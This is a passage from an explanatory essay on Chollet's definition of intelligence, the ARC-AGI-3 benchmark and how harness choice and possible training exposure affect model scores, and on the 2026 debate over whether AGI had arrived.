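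Leaving out some averaging over the ways training might go, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two trainees at the institute learn to convert old rent figures to a new definition and end up equally good at it. They started with the same knowledge, but one needed 10 worked examples and the other needed 100. A program with the conversion rules built in does the job just as well. With made-up numbers, the last part of the formula gives:

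| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee who needed 10 examples | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Trainee who needed 100 examples | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Program with the rules built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. If the institute only ever needed this one conversion, it might sensibly choose the program, and Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when one only wants the specified task done. The differences between the three matter when the definition changes again.

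Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on the length of the shortest program, so it serves as a guide to designing tests. Chollet didn't claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. An analyst near retirement who is slow to learn new software may still be the most intelligent person in the building, as most people use the word.

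Chollet puts learning at the centre, but he thinks general intelligence comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of tasks a system can learn and how efficiently it learns them. He rejects the view, held by Ruthenis, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. People have limits too, since they are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

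### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet has since designed a series of tests based on this idea. The third, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), came out in March 2026. It has 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players would need little more than a basic grasp of objects, space and simple physics. They also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

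Players score highly for learning a game in few moves. On each level, the number of moves a person needed is divided by the number the AI needed, and the result is squared to give the score. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

The foundation's claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The human standard comes from people who completed the level. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above a typical person's score.

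When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI system scored 0.5%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores on a set of 55 private games were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

### What the harness adds

In the standard harness, the model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The other harness, called the provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises the earlier parts of a long session. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at several settings for how much it thinks before answering:

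| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With the adapter, the amount of effort hardly affected the score. Astra also cost less to run with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

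OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation.

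The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra must be working out the rules, but it does this much less reliably without access to its earlier reasoning. The human testers could remember theirs, so the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. An analyst who forgot every thought after each decision and had only a page of notes might also do badly. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because each gets the same conditions. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in that harness.

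Other harnesses supply part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. On a version of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness, but on yet another game it scored zero with or without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

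Supporters of the assembly view can point out that the system that scored 99.9% was assembled from a model and a memory. But the memory is more like one of the brain's mechanisms than a program for a subtask. It helped with games that nobody had designed it for, while the Duke harness helped with some games and not others. Supporters of the single-capacity view can say that Astra already had the capacity and only needed a memory. The result doesn't refute either view, but it is evidence against the idea that each new task needs its own part.

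Later models have also scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that these scores may come from either harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter.

### Whether practice bought the score

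Chollet's argument that extensive training can produce skill without efficient learning also applies to his own test. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system makes in a new game, which limits the experience it can gain there, but it doesn't measure what the system learned in training. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra learned very efficiently within games, but its overall efficiency depends on how much similar material it had seen before.

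Developers may have trained models on the earlier tests, deliberately or not. Those tests used grids of numbers that stood for colours. When the foundation checked Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention colours or name the test.

The format of ARC-AGI-3 was also public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

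This is evidence about Opus 5, and Astra may be different. Practice with the genre also can't fully explain the results, because the private games were designed to be unlike the public ones, and a player still has to discover the rules of each. Human testers had probably played video games before too. We can reasonably conclude that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game very quickly, but how well it would learn an unfamiliar kind of work remains uncertain.

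Some researchers think the amount of training AI systems need is a reason not to call them AGI. Joscha Bach, who helped promote the term early on, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do despite having read far less. Chollet's formula also gives a lower score to a system that needs a lot of information to learn, though it counts only information relevant to the task. It would also count what evolution built into people, which nobody knows how to measure.

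### Learning on the job

The provider adapter preserves Astra's reasoning during a game, but learning a job requires keeping what one has learned for months or years, across many different pieces of work. When the definition of rent changes in week three, a good analyst allows for it in that report and the next one, and may start checking other official figures for similar changes.

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence doesn't cover learning that carries over from one task to the next. For simplicity, he assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, although he says the definition could be extended to learning over a lifetime. Two systems could therefore learn every new task equally fast, even if only one of them got better at the job from year to year.

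An AI system could retain what it learns in at least three ways:

1. The harness saves notes, and the model reads them at the start of the next project.
2. Someone trains the model further on the institute's own work, which changes the model itself.
3. The developer collects examples from many customers and uses them to train the next model.

Notes are enough for facts, such as the date of the new definition. They work less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as seeing at once that a figure looks wrong. Further training might teach a model such skills, but the institute would have to check that it hadn't made the model worse at something else. The institute could also wait for the next model, which would spread lessons to everyone, as Drexler proposed, but wouldn't include local details such as which official at the statistics office answers the phone.

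A columnist for the Argentine news site Infobae, who helps organisations adopt AI, also distinguishes storing files from learning from experience. The columnist describes an agent that took an hour to solve a problem that had taken days, then misread a two-line instruction the next morning.

The institute could test this by using the same model for a year, comparing its first reports with its last, and then running it again without its notes. If the improvement disappeared, it came from the notes. That might not matter to the institute as long as it kept them.

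### The "AGI era"

The results on ARC-AGI-3 were part of a wider argument about whether AI had crossed a threshold. At a briefing for Astra's release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Jensen Huang of Nvidia then said that AGI had arrived.

Brockman was less definite when reporters asked for details. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he expected that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. That amounts to admitting that there had been no moment everyone recognised. In a separate interview quoted by the AGI Society, he said he personally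 thought "we're there".

According to the Swiss newspaper Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, his case was a practical one, that a single system now solved hard scientific problems and also did ordinary office work, using the same software as people. Blick objected that if AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute a claim that it has arrived. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI either, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

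ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

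ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI, so this is not moving the goalposts. Passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. The tests ARC Prize is considering next, of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, are a more serious concern. Few people could pass such tests, so failing them would not show that a system falls short of human level.

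The AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and found no single answer. Astra had strong results on mathematics and computer use. For Turing's imitation game, the comparison relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Other proposed tests include Nilsson's employment test and tests that need a robot.

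Ethan Mollick judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost matched human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which was how he defined AGI in his November post on One Useful Thing. He called the model "Jagged AGI" because it still fell well behind people in some parts of many tasks.

Simple errors were no longer the main problem. Mollick asked the model to do original research on business formation, and it chose a good question, found the data and wrote a paper that he considered close to a real contribution. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course in an enjoyable form, its first version was accurate but not enjoyable. The model hadn't noticed these faults itself, though it could fix such faults in minutes once he pointed them out.

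### A property or a region

Without the adapter, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. This doesn't by itself show that AI crossed a threshold, because part of the steepness comes from the scoring, which makes steady improvement in efficiency look sudden. An AI that needs three times as many moves as a person gets 11%, one that needs a quarter more gets 64%, and one that needs the same number gets 100%.

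ARC Prize did observe something more like a threshold within individual games. Leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understood it. But a model can understand one game and not another. As with tasks at work, models pass many small thresholds at different times, so their overall performance rises gradually, and none of these thresholds is the point at which a model becomes general.

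One reading of the dispute is that general intelligence was never a single property. Most participants accept the same test scores, yet they give very different dates for the arrival of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had already called the language models of 2023 AGI, told Musser that it arrived when machines acquired language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Brockman points to September 2026, and Bach thinks it hasn't happened yet. If general intelligence were one thing that a system either had or lacked, researchers should be able to find a test that settled whether a system had it.

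Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares progress towards AGI to driving towards a region. Someone driving from London to the Scottish Highlands may not be able to say exactly where the Highlands begin, but they can tell that they are getting closer, and by Inverness nobody doubts that they have arrived. Vague borders don't show that there is no destination, so Brockman could be right both that AGI is fuzzy and that AI has been moving towards it.

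However, the comparison to maps assumes that the definitions of AGI describe roughly the same thing. If they do, a system that comes close to meeting one definition should soon come close to meeting the others. But if AGI is only a label for unrelated achievements, a system could fully meet one definition without making any progress towards another.

For intellectual work on a computer, the evidence favours treating AGI as a range of abilities with vague boundaries. In 2026, the same families of models made large gains in mathematics, unfamiliar games and complete freelance projects. They also came closer to Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though they still fell short of it. Definitions of AGI differ more if it also has to include physical work, or learning a job over several years.

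Irving's comparison of AGI to the Highlands supports the idea that AGI is a meaningful goal, but not the claim that a system becomes general all at once. AGI may include many different capacities, just as the Highlands contain mountains, lochs and towns. Engineers might reach human-level AI by training one general model, assembling many parts, or combining the two. The comparison is therefore compatible with both the assembly view and a gradual version of the single-capacity view.

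The comparison with a single car also leaves out the unevenness that Mollick describes. A model may be well past the threshold in mathematics but still short of it in editorial judgment, so people can reasonably disagree about when it has crossed. Someone who needs a proof can use the model once its mathematics is good enough, but the housing institute has to wait until the model is good enough at every skill its reports depend on.
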